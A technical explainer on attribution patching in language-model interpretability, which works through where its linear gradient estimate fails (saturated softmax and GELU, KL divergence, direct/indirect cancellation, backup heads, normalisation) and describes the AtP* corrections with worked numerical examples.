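# Attribution patching: how its linear approximation fails, and how to report results that depend on it

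## Activation patching and its gradient estimate

Attribution patching estimates how much each internal part of a language model contributes to a particular output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as the effort to turn a network's inner computations into algorithms that a person can follow. Activation patching measures a part's contribution directly, by replacing the part's value with one from a different input, running the model again and recording how the output changes. This takes one run per part, and a large model can have billions of parts. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with one calculation from gradients, the slopes of the output with respect to each internal value. The calculation assumes that the output changes linearly with each internal value. Because the model is nonlinear, the resulting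 errors can hide an important part or inflate a trivial one.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, the vector has 768 entries. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

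Attention heads move information between positions, and GPT-2 small has 12 of them in each of its 12 layers. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. It compares the query with each key, and the softmax function turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The head then copies a third vector, the value, from each position in proportion to that position's weight. The other half of each layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a bank of neurons that each take a weighted sum of the stream at their own position and pass it through a curved function. A normalisation step rescales the stream before each head or MLP reads it, and again before a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The model gives tokens with higher logits a higher probability of coming next.

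In this report, a component is any part of the model whose activation a researcher can replace, such as an attention head's output, a single query vector, a neuron, or the whole residual stream at one position.

### Patching one pair of prompts

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI). Two people are named in a sentence, one is named again as the giver of something, and the model should supply the other name. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time across 100,000 examples. They traced most of this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads.

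*Attribution Patching*, the write-up in which Nanda introduced the gradient method, uses the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the store ...", with the answer "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes only the second "John" to "Mary", so the answer becomes "John". The metric, M, is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" at the final position. Suppose M is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one.

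The researcher first runs the model on the clean prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt to get a baseline. In a second run on the corrupted prompt, the researcher replaces one component's activation, such as the output of one attention head at the last position, with the stored clean one and lets the later layers recompute. If M is now −1.5, the exact effect of the patch is 1.5. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) divides this kind of effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, here 6, which gives 0.25 on a scale where 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. The researcher then repeats the patched run for the next component.

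In Nanda's sweep over the residual stream, patching the early layers has its effect at the second subject name, the only token that differs between the prompts. During layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the final position, where the model makes its prediction. The sweep shows where the information about who is giving the bag is, but not what the model computes from it. It also cannot show how the model recognises that a name should come next, because the model does that on both prompts.

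The logit difference suits this work because it is close to a linear function of the final residual stream, and because a component that raises both names' logits equally does not affect it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust it most among the common metrics but warn that a patch that simply damages the model can pull the two logits together. In the example, that would move M from −3 to 0, which would look like half a recovery.

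A researcher can also reverse the patch direction by swapping which run supplies the activation and which receives it. This changes what the result means.

| | Clean into corrupted | Corrupted into clean |
|---|---|---|
| Other names | Denoising, causal tracing | Noising, resample ablation |
| Activation before the patch | Corrupted value | Clean value |
| Change that the patch makes | Clean minus corrupted | Corrupted minus clean |
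| Meaning of a large effect | This activation is enough to restore the behaviour | The behaviour depends on this activation |

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with a component C that needs both of two earlier components, A and B. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run has no effect because B is still corrupted, while corrupting A alone in the clean run breaks C. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A is enough, and corrupting A has no effect because B still supplies what C needs. A zero effect in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a component is irrelevant. Activation patching measures the exact effect of one replacement in one context, and the gradient method estimates only that effect.

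### The linear estimate

Write a for the activation before the patch and δ for the change that the patch makes. If the prompt and everything else that does not depend on the component stay fixed, M is a function of this one activation, and the exact effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Taylor's theorem expands the first term around a:

M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient, the slope of M with respect to each number in the activation, and H is the Hessian, the matrix that records how those slopes change as the activation moves. Attribution patching keeps the gradient term and drops the rest:

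Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

A head's output is a vector, so the dot product multiplies each entry's slope by that entry's change and adds the results. The error, E = Δ − Δ̂, is the sum of the dropped terms. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), the source of this notation, treats the quadratic term ½ δᵀHδ as the main part of the error.

For example, suppose the slope of M at a neuron's current activation is 0.4 and the patch would raise the activation by 2, so Δ̂ = 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. If running the patch raises M by only 0.5, the error is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and the estimate overstates the neuron's effect by 60%. One curve with these values is M(a + t) = M(a) + 0.4t − 0.075t², where t is the change in activation. Its slope falls from 0.4 at t = 0 to 0.1 at t = 2. Using the slope at t = 2 would give an estimate of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which is too small.

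The linearisation point, the run on which the researcher takes the gradient, is thus part of the score's definition, and published versions differ on it. Nanda takes the gradient on the corrupted run and estimates the effect of inserting the clean activation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, take it on the clean run and estimate the effect of inserting the corrupted activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also uses the clean run, with the log-probability of the correct answer as the metric, and sums each component's score over all token positions. Switching runs changes the curve itself, not just the end from which it is approximated, because the rest of the model is then processing a different prompt. A component's two scores can therefore differ in size.

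### Why one backward pass is enough

The estimate saves computation because one backward pass gives the gradients for every component. It would save nothing if each component needed a separate gradient calculation. The pass uses backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients when engineers train a neural network. Backpropagation starts from M at the output and works backwards, using the slopes at each layer to compute the slopes at the layer before. On its way to the model's weights, it computes the slope of M with respect to every intermediate activation. Attribution patching stores these slopes, which training uses only as intermediate results. The same pass works for all components because every estimate starts from the same unpatched run. Exact patching has to recompute the later layers for each patch, because each patch changes their inputs.

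Attribution patching takes a forward pass on the clean prompt, a forward pass on the corrupted prompt and a backward pass on one of them. The two forward passes give every a and δ, and each score then takes only elementwise arithmetic. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so Nanda estimates the total at roughly four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as much compute as the estimate. Nanda concedes that this comparison is a little unfair, because a careful experimenter would patch large blocks first and subdivide only the ones that matter.

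At the scale of single neurons, even a clever search takes a lot of compute. Kramár and colleagues give the example of DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B. According to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), it has 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, with four times that many neurons (32,768) in each layer. Counting each neuron separately at each position of a 1,024-token prompt gives 80 × 32,768 × 1,024, or about 2.7 billion, components. An exhaustive sweep needs that many forward passes for a single pair of prompts, which would take 31 days at a thousand passes a second, while the gradient estimate still needs the equivalent of about four passes.

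Researchers usually want an average over many prompt pairs, which multiplies the compute needed for both methods. Kramár and colleagues define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect. For the estimate, they take absolute values before averaging, so that positive and negative estimates on different prompt pairs do not cancel and lower the component's rank. The two quantities can therefore differ even if every individual estimate is exact.

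### From components to edges

A list of important heads leaves open which of them feed which. To find out, researchers treat the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output enters another's input. Because the residual stream is a sum, the input to a later component v contains the output of each earlier component u as a separate term. A researcher can replace that term in v's input and leave u's contribution to everything else alone. The linear estimate of the effect is

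Δ̂(u→v) = ∇M(input to v) · δᵤ

where δᵤ is the change in u's output and the gradient counts only the influence that reaches M through v. A head has separate query, key and value inputs, so one earlier component can have three edges into it. If the researcher also treats the normalisation factor as a constant, the scores of all edges into a query add up to the query's own score.

The number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of components, which makes exact patching even harder. Even GPT-2 small has on the order of 10,000 edges between its heads, MLPs and residual stream (*Beyond Patching*, 2026), and each would need its own forward pass.

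Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned the edge estimate into a procedure called edge attribution patching. It scores every edge on a set of prompt pairs, averages the absolute scores, and keeps the top k edges as the circuit. They compared the results with circuits from earlier research for IOI, predicting a later year and completing Python documentation. On two of the three tasks, the procedure recovered the known circuit better than ACDC, a slower algorithm that prunes edges by exact patching. This is evidence about ranking more than about accuracy, because an edge's score can be far from its exact effect and the edge can still be correctly kept or dropped. Syed and colleagues suggest running ACDC afterwards on the edges the procedure keeps.

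### How researchers use the scores

Nanda proposed attribution patching for generating hypotheses. A researcher would use the scores to shortlist components of a large model, then test the shortlist with activation patching or a stricter method such as causal scrubbing, which patches many components at once to check a whole proposed mechanism. Zhang and Wang describe current practice similarly, with researchers using low-compute approximations for the broad search and direct interventions for a few candidates.

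In circuit discovery the scores often carry more weight than that. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes a pipeline of two stages, scoring and selection, in which the selected edges are the circuit. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) is a recent example. It scores edges with a variant that averages gradients along the path between the two inputs, keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores at their clean values and patches every other edge with its corrupted value. It then computes the circuit's faithfulness:

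F(k) = (M of the circuit − M corrupted) / (M clean − M corrupted)

A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's clean performance. This test uses real runs of the model, so it does not depend on the linear estimate, but it measures only the circuit as a whole. A low value shows that the selection went wrong somewhere but not which edge is at fault, and a high value does not confirm any individual score.

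When researchers do check individual scores, a false positive does much less harm than a false negative. Kramár and colleagues call this check verification. They rank components by the absolute value of the estimate and patch them exactly, starting from the top. A false positive is a component with a large estimate and little real effect. Patching it takes one forward pass, and the exact result then replaces the estimate. A false negative has a large real effect but a small estimate, so it ranks low and may never be patched. Suppose a researcher has enough compute for 1,000 exact patches among Chinchilla's 2.7 billion neuron components. If the estimate ranks an important neuron 50,000th, the researcher won't patch it, and the verified results won't show that it was missed. The researcher would have to patch every component to rule out such cases completely.

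Kramár and colleagues judge an estimation method by the number of forward passes it takes to find and verify the K components with the largest true effects. A single badly ranked component can account for most of those passes. The false negatives they found came mainly from flat regions of the model's functions, where the gradient is close to zero, and from opposing effects that nearly cancel.

The asymmetry holds only if the estimates are verified with exact patching. Otherwise, a false positive stays in the published circuit. The effect of a sign error also depends on how the estimates are ranked. If the ranking ignores signs, a large estimate with the wrong sign still reaches the top of the list, and exact patching then corrects it. But for one of its two measures, the shared-task paper ranks edges by their signed scores, so a helpful edge with a strongly negative estimate drops to the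 bottom and becomes a false negative.

According to Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, checking the largest estimates is an effective way to use a limited number of exact measurements. But a component with a large effect does not necessarily have a large error in its estimate, and the top-ranked components are not a representative sample for judging the unchecked estimates. When Zhang and colleagues have only one prompt, they therefore use some of the measurements on components from every level of the ranking.

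## Saturation and cancellation: why important components are missed

A function is saturated where its curve is nearly flat. Nanda's examples from a transformer are an attention weight close to zero or one, a neuron far into the negative tail of its activation function, and the log-probability of a token that the model already confidently predicts. If the unpatched activation is in a flat region, the gradient there is close to zero and so is the estimate, even if the patch moves the activation out of that region and the exact effect is large.

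### How one key turns the softmax into a sigmoid

Write s_k for the score that an attention head gives position k when it compares the query with the key there. After the softmax, the weight on position t is

w_t = exp(s_t) / Σₖ exp(s_k)

Suppose a researcher patches only the key at position t. The other scores stay fixed, so their part of the sum is a constant, exp(c). Dividing the top and bottom by exp(s_t) gives

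w_t = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), where x = s_t − c

This is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. Here x is the position's score relative to all the other positions combined. At x = 0 the position gets half of the head's attention, and at x = 6 it gets 99.75%. The slope is w_t(1 − w_t), which is 0.25 at x = 0 and 0.0025 at x = 6.

If the patch moves this relative score from 6 to 0, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5, a change of −0.498. Attribution patching multiplies the slope at 6 by the change in score, which gives 0.0025 × (−6), or about −0.015. This understates the change about 34-fold. For the reverse move, from 0 to 6, the slope at the starting point is 0.25 and the estimate is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. The true change is 0.498, so the estimate is about three times too large and exceeds 1, the most a weight can change.

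| Relative score before | Relative score after | True change in weight | Slope before the patch | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | −0.498 | 0.0025 | −0.015 |
| 0 | 6 | +0.498 | 0.25 | +1.5 |
| 6 | −6 | −0.995 | 0.0025 | −0.030 |
| −0.85 | 0.85 | +0.40 | 0.21 | +0.36 |

Suppose that M rises by 4 for each unit of attention weight on this position. The exact effect of the first patch is then about −2.0, a third of the gap between M = 3 and M = −3 in the earlier example with John and Mary, but the estimate is −0.06. A researcher who takes the gradient on the run where the attention score is 6 will probably discard this key, while one who takes it on the other run will rank it near the top.

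Changing the linearisation point does not always help. In the third row of the table, the head moves all its attention away from the position, and the curve is equally flat at both ends, so the estimate is about 34 times too small from either side. *EAP-GP* (2025) allows for this case by defining saturation as the segments of the path between the two activations where the gradient stays close to zero. The integrated gradients correction averages gradients along this path, so it can pick up the steep part in the middle. In the last row, the weight changes moderately, from about 0.3 to 0.7, and the error is only 11%. Nanda expects the linear estimate to work well for this kind of patch.

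A patched query changes all the scores at once, so the softmax no longer reduces to a single sigmoid, but it is still flat when one position dominates. Raising the score of position j changes its own weight at the rate w_j(1 − w_j) and the weight of any other position k at the rate −w_j·w_k. If one weight is close to 1, the others are close to 0, and so are all these rates. A new query could therefore move the head's attention to a different word even though the gradient is close to 0. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a score's gradient can also vanish at moderate weights, if the positions that share the attention hold similar information.

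How often a patch crosses the flat region depends on its size. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives a rule of thumb: a small attention weight α becomes large only once its score has changed by about log(1/α). For a weight of 0.0025 this is about 6, the distance in the example. Smaller changes leave the weight small, so the estimate's error hardly matters. The same paper finds that replacing a model's whole hidden state keeps 0.90 of its effect when the attention weights are held fixed. Most of that effect therefore passes through other routes, such as the values that heads copy. Queries and keys, however, affect the output only through the attention weights.

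This fits what Kramár and colleagues found in the language model Pythia-12B. They used a prompt about Barcelona and Spain and a matching corrupted prompt about Beijing and China, then ranked the attention components by exact effect and by estimated effect. Many components with large exact effects, especially queries and keys, ranked low by estimated effect. In many of these cases, the patch changed an attention weight by a large amount.

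### Neurons, confident predictions and KL divergence

The neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia use the GELU activation function, GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where z is the neuron's input and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. GELU(z) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. In between, it dips slightly below zero, so its slope in the negative tail is small and negative.

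Suppose a patch raises a neuron's input from −3 to 1. The output rises from −0.004 to 0.841, a change of 0.845. The slope at −3 is −0.012, so the linear estimate of the change is −0.012 × 4 = −0.048. The estimate has the wrong sign and about 1/18 of the true magnitude.

Researchers can avoid this error by treating the neuron's output, rather than its input, as the component. The exact effect is the same either way, because the input affects the model only through the output. The estimate improves because it uses the true change in the output, 0.845, and needs only the gradient of M with respect to the output. Kramár and colleagues define their neuron components this way for that reason.

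The choice does not help components earlier in the network. The gradient for a head in layer 3 passes through every later neuron that the head influences, and a neuron in the flat tail of its activation function passes almost none of it back. For edges that end at a neuron, Kramár and colleagues suggest estimating the change in the neuron's input linearly and then recomputing GELU exactly. This adds no multiplications when each neuron is a separate node, but it takes a lot of computation when a whole MLP layer is one node and the prompt is short.

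The final softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, saturates in a similar way. If the other logits stay fixed, the log-probability of the correct token is −log(1 + exp(−x)), where x is now that token's logit relative to the others combined. The curve is nearly straight when x is very negative and levels off at zero when x is large. Moving x from 6 to 0 lowers the log-probability by 0.691, but the slope at 6 predicts a fall of only 0.015. The logit difference avoids this problem because it does not use the final softmax.

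A flat output distorts the ranking on a single prompt less than one might expect from these numbers. If p is the probability of the correct token, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to every logit contains the factor 1 − p. When the model is confident, this factor shrinks every component's estimate in the same proportion, which leaves much of their order intact. Kramár and colleagues used the negative log-probability for their main results, and their checks with other metrics on IOI gave some evidence that the choice of metric mattered little. Averaging over prompts causes a larger distortion because it gives confident prompts less weight. A prompt on which the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9975 has a factor of 0.0025, while one with a probability of 0.5 has a factor of 0.5, so the uncertain prompt counts 200 times as much in the average, other things being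 equal.

With Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as the metric, the estimates can fail completely. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Researchers use it to compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after a patch, which works for any task because it does not require them to name a right and a wrong answer. If P is the distribution before the patch and Q the one after it, the metric is

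KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) · log(P(token) / Q(token))

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) between the model's original output distribution P and its patched distribution Q is never negative, and it is zero when Q = P. Before any patch, the model's output is P, so the metric is at its minimum, where the gradient of a smooth function is zero. Attribution patching therefore gives every component an estimate of exactly zero, so it cannot work with this metric, as Syed and colleagues point out. For example, if a patch changes the probabilities of two possible answers from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, the KL divergence is 0.37, but the estimate is 0.

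Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using task-specific metrics, such as the logit difference. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, could still use KL divergence because they took gradients on blends of the two prompts, where the divergence is not at its minimum. Whether the gradient is zero also depends on the reference distribution. If a researcher patches clean activations into the corrupted run and measures the distance to the clean distribution, the distance usually starts above zero and the gradient is usually nonzero.

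Flat regions can also make an estimate too large when the patch moves an activation into one, as in the second row of the table. On a Python documentation-completion task, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between estimated and exact edge effects (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects on average. For the most extreme edges, the metric rose steeply and then levelled off as the researchers moved the activation towards its corrupted value.

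### When direct and indirect effects cancel

An estimate can also be close to zero when none of the functions involved is flat. A component adds its output to the residual stream, and that output affects the logits in two ways. The direct effect is the output's own contribution to the final sum. The indirect effect comes from later heads and MLPs, which change their own outputs in response. These changes often oppose the direct effect. Edin and colleagues list several known sources of such "self-repair", including neurons that erase what earlier components wrote.

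Suppose a patch has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, so the exact total is 0.10. The direct route is close to linear, and the gradient estimates its effect correctly. The indirect route passes through attention and GELU, and the gradient overstates the size of its effect by 10%, giving −0.99. The estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

An ordinary error in the indirect effect causes a large relative error in the total here because the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. The indirect effect is nine times as large as the total, so a 10% error in the indirect effect becomes a 90% error in the total. If the gradient had understated the indirect effect by 10%, as −0.81, the estimate would have been 0.19. If it had overstated the indirect effect by 20%, as −1.08, the estimate would have been −0.08, which has the wrong sign.

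Cancellation also happens when researchers average signed effects over many prompts, but this is a different problem. Suppose a head's exact effects on four prompts are 0.5, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.3. The average is 0.025, although the head matters on every prompt. There is no approximation error here, and exact patching gives the same average. Kramár and colleagues measure this with a cancellation ratio:

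1 − |sum of the effects| / (sum of their absolute values)

The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. For the four prompts it is 1 − 0.1/1.5, or about 0.93. They report that effects often cancel this way across IOI prompts.

Kramár and colleagues take the absolute values of their estimates before averaging them. This doesn't prevent direct and indirect effects from cancelling, because they cancel inside the backward pass, before there is an estimate for the prompt. In the example above, taking the absolute value leaves the estimate at 0.01. With absolute values, the head with four mixed effects would score 0.375 even if every estimate were perfect, while its true contribution (the size of its average effect) is 0.025. Whether this head is a false positive depends on whether the researcher wants components that push the answer in a consistent direction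 or components that matter on individual prompts.

### Recomputing the softmax

AtP* is Kramár and colleagues' improved version of attribution patching. It adds fixes for saturated attention and for cancellation between direct and indirect effects.

The repair for attention applies to queries and keys. Instead of using a linear approximation for everything after the patched vector, it computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only from the weights onwards. For a query, the estimate is

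Δ̂ = (w_patched − w_clean) · ∂M/∂w

Here w_clean is the vector of attention weights in the clean run, w_patched is the vector computed from the corrupted query and the clean keys, and ∂M/∂w is the gradient of M with respect to the weights. In the sigmoid example, the change in weight is −0.498 instead of −0.015. With a slope of 4, the estimate becomes −2.0, which matches the exact effect.

Computing w_patched for every query takes about as much work as the attention step of one forward pass. Keys are harder, because every later position reads the same key. The estimate for a key at position t has to add up the changes at all the queries that can see it:

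Δ̂ = Σ_q (w_q with key t patched − w_q clean) · ∂M/∂w_q

On a prompt of T tokens, each of the T keys affects up to T queries, and each query has up to T weights, so computing every changed weight separately would take on the order of T³ operations per head. But changing the score at one position leaves the other positions' weights in the same proportions to each other, so the new weight at that position determines the rest. For example, suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and patching the first key raises its weight to 0.75. The other two must now sum to 0.25 and keep their ratio of 3 to 2, so they become 0.15 and 0.10.

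The sigmoid formula gives the new weight on position t, so the calculation needs only one number for each pair of key and query. This reduces the work to O(T²) operations, a thousand times fewer on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. The repair for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

This estimate still treats everything after the attention weights as linear. If the head's new output moves a later neuron out of the flat tail of its activation function, the repaired estimate misses that effect, as the original did. The repair also does not improve estimates for head outputs, values or neurons, because they do not feed directly into a softmax.

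### Dropping one layer's gradient at a time

The repair for cancellation is called GradDrop. The gradient for a component is a sum over all the paths from that component to the output, and each path passes through some of the later layers and skips the rest. GradDrop sets the gradient through one layer's output to zero, which removes every path that uses the layer, and recomputes the estimate for every component. It does this for each of the model's L layers in turn and combines the results:

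score = (1 / (L − 1)) · Σ_ℓ |Δ̂_ℓ|

Δ̂_ℓ is the estimate with layer ℓ dropped. The sum has L terms but is divided by L − 1, because dropping the component's own layer removes all its paths and makes that term zero.

Suppose the component with a direct effect of 1.00 and an estimated indirect effect of −0.99 is in layer 3 of a 12-layer model, and the whole indirect effect passes through layer 8. Dropping layer 3 gives an estimate of 0. Dropping layer 8 removes the indirect effect and gives 1.00. Dropping any of the other ten layers leaves the estimate at 0.01. The twelve estimates sum to 1.10, and dividing by 11 gives a score of 0.10, ten times the original estimate.

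This score matches the true effect only by coincidence. In a 48-layer model, the same component would score 0.03, because the one layer that reveals its effect would count for less in the average. GradDrop helps move such components up the ranking, but its score is not a corrected measurement. The score also has no sign, because the formula averages absolute values, so researchers cannot use it directly to rank components by signed effect.

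Averaging limits the false positives that the method could create by inflating every score. If a component's effect does not depend on any later layer, L − 1 of the terms equal the original estimate and one is zero, so its score stays the same. Kramár and colleagues argue that the score can be much larger than the original estimate only if effects along different paths largely cancel.

GradDrop needs L extra backward passes, or about half as many if the code reuses intermediate results. For a 48-layer model, the shorter version takes the equivalent of roughly 49 forward passes, compared with about four for ordinary attribution patching and billions for an exhaustive sweep over neurons. Kramár and colleagues leave GradDrop out for edges. Opposing routes already appear as separate edges with opposite signs, and the extra passes would multiply a much larger calculation.

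To check whether cancellation had hidden the components that GradDrop recovered, Kramár and colleagues computed each component's direct-effect ratio, the size of its direct effect divided by the size of its total effect. In the worked example, this ratio is 1.00/0.10 = 10. For the three worst-ranked important neurons that GradDrop recovered in Pythia-12B, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77.

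The two high ratios fit the explanation well. If the neuron with a ratio of 12.2 has a direct effect with the same sign as its total effect, its indirect effect must be 11.2 times the total in the opposite direction. A 9% error in the gradient's estimate of that indirect effect would be enough to hide the neuron. The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so direct and indirect effects cannot have cancelled. GradDrop may have helped by separating two indirect paths that opposed each other, but this can't be confirmed from the ratio. Three neurons from one pair of prompts are also a small sample.

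### Tests on Pythia models

Kramár and colleagues tested AtP* on four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They used two kinds of component at every token position: each head's query, key, value and output, and each MLP neuron. The prompts were the pair about Barcelona and Beijing, an IOI pair, and a pair of unrelated passages from the Pile, a large text dataset. They also used sets of 120 IOI pairs and 100 pairs in which the model must choose between "a" and "an".

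Ordinary attribution patching found and verified the most important components in fewer forward passes than every alternative that does not use gradients, such as patching components in random groups and then searching the groups with large effects. AtP* was even better at finding every important component. On the city prompts, most of the improvement for attention components came from recomputing the softmax. GradDrop made a large difference to the few neurons that ordinary attribution patching had ranked worst. AtP* needed far fewer passes to find 90% of the important components than to find all of them, so only a small minority of components were still badly ranked. The estimates were only somewhat less effective on the unrelated passages, where the patch changes far more than one detail.

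GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts. They attribute this to near-perfect cancellation being specific to particular prompts. A component might have a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90 on one prompt, then 1.00 and −0.60 on the next, which raises its average score even without a repair. They therefore recommend both repairs for a single pair of prompts. For many prompts, they recommend only the softmax repair for attention components and ordinary attribution patching for neurons.

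Averaging does not reliably remove other errors. Zhang and colleagues found in GPT-2 that four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and that a component's error on one set of prompts predicted its error on another. A head whose attention saturates on every prompt from the same template would have this kind of consistent error. That may be why recomputing the softmax still helped on the larger IOI set when GradDrop no longer did.

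In their tests, Kramár and colleagues compared rankings but did not measure how close the estimates were to the exact effects, or how many false positives there were. They also mainly tested patching corrupted activations into the clean run. When they reversed the direction on IOI, AtP* looked notably worse, and they had no satisfactory explanation. AtP* already computes the attention weights exactly in both directions, so the lopsided sigmoid in the patched head itself is unlikely to be the cause. They don't guarantee that AtP* finds every important component, but they offer a statistical test that bounds the size of any effect it may have missed.

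Zhang and Wang argue that repairs like these are incomplete in principle, because most of the error comes from how the later network responds, not from the function next to the patched component. They compared the curvature of M as a function of a neuron's input with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. The curvature of M was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). In one of their examples, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2, which helps detect the repeated name in IOI, ranks 7th by exact effect but 27th by estimate, and the estimate is 4.4 times too small. The patched component is the head's output, so recomputing the head's own softmax would not change its score.

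This is good evidence that the softmax repair cannot catch everything, but weaker evidence against AtP* as a whole. Zhang and Wang left AtP* out of their comparison because it works on different components, so they did not test either repair. Their measurements also concern correcting for a softmax's curvature, which is different from recomputing the softmax exactly. One of their results suggests that the nearest function can matter a lot. Their second-order correction reduced the error by 56–67% for neurons' inputs but by only 2–7% for their outputs, and only the activation function lies between the two.

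### Backup heads

All these comparisons treat exact patching as the truth, but a small exact effect can be misleading when a model has backup heads. In GPT-2 small, name mover heads copy the correct name to the output in IOI. If a researcher removes one, backup heads in later layers change their attention and partly compensate for it. The exact effect of the patch can then be small, even though the model relied on the name mover before the patch.

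Nanda noticed that the linear estimate sometimes gives a name mover head a large score even though backup heads cancel its loss over the full patch, and calls this "a feature not a bug". The backup heads respond through the softmax and the product of queries and keys, which are strongly nonlinear, so a linear approximation is unlikely to reproduce the cancellation. The estimated effect will probably be large, though perhaps with the wrong sign.

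Saturation can produce this result. Suppose that removing the name mover lowers M by 1.0 directly and the backup heads restore 0.9, so the exact effect is −0.1. If the backup heads' attention is in a flat region during the unpatched run, the gradient includes almost none of their response. The estimate is then about −1.0, which is a poor estimate of the patch's effect but a good indication of what the name mover normally does. If the backup heads respond in proportion from the start, the gradient includes their response and the estimate is about −0.1. Linear estimates will therefore reveal some backed-up heads and miss others. Edin and colleagues give cases of self-repair in which the gradient underestimates a component, just as exact patching does.

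Nanda's argument also conflicts with the usual advice to verify large estimates. Under the definitions in this report, a name mover with an estimate of −1.0 and an exact effect of −0.1 is a false positive, and a researcher who follows the standard procedure will remove it from the list. To distinguish it from a component that does nothing, the researcher can measure its direct effect, which excludes the later heads' response. Kramár and colleagues note that the direct effect is easy to compute for every component, but it is zero for any component whose output does not reach the final position directly. A more general test is to patch the suspected backup heads together with the name mover. If M falls by much more than the sum of their separate effects, the heads were compensating for each other.

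Nanda suspects that GPT-2 learned these backups because its training randomly switched off 10% of the attention weights, which makes it risky to depend on one head. Most newer models are trained without this step, and Nanda says they still show redundancy, but less.

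## Normalisation, large patches and interacting components

A saturated softmax distorts the estimates for the components that feed one head. Normalisation can distort the estimate for any component, because every head and MLP reads the residual stream through a normalisation step. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the stream's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which leaves out the subtraction. In both versions only the division is nonlinear. Apart from a constant factor, it divides a vector v by its own length:

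f(v) = v / |v|

### What the gradient removes

Suppose a patch adds a small change δ to v. The numerator changes by δ. The length changes by v̂ · δ, where v̂ = v/|v| is the vector of length 1 that points the same way as v. The quotient rule combines these into

linear change in f = (δ − v̂(v̂ · δ)) / |v|

The term v̂(v̂ · δ) is the part of δ parallel to the current stream. The gradient subtracts it, leaving only the part at right angles to the stream. This is correct for a patch that only stretches the stream, because v and 2v normalise to the same vector, but wrong for a large patch that turns the stream in a new direction. Such a patch also removes the old direction, and the gradient omits this loss.

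For example, suppose v is (1, 0) and the patch replaces it with (0, 1). Both vectors already have length 1, so normalisation leaves them unchanged. Here δ is (−1, 1) and its parallel part is (−1, 0), so the gradient gives an estimated change of (0, 1). If M is the first coordinate, the patch reduces M from 1 to 0, but the estimated change in M is zero.

Nanda suggests treating the length as a constant only in the backward pass, so that no gradient flows through it and the predicted change becomes δ/|v|. This frozen variant fixes the example above, but it fails in the case that the ordinary gradient handles correctly. If a patch changes v from (1, 0) to (2, 0), the frozen variant predicts a change of (1, 0), although the normalised vector does not change.

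| Patch | True change after normalisation | Gradient | Frozen length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) to (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| (1, 0) to (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) to (1.1, 0.1) | (−0.004, 0.091) | (0, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1) |

An appendix by Kramár and colleagues compares the two variants on a toy model that only divides a vector by its length. By their formulas, the frozen variant's error is the difference in length between the old and new vectors divided by the old length, whatever the angle θ between them. If the lengths are equal, that error is zero and the gradient's error is 1 − cos θ. With a few exceptions, freezing reduces the error when the cosine similarity is below ½ (an angle of more than 60 degrees). At smaller angles, it often increases the error.

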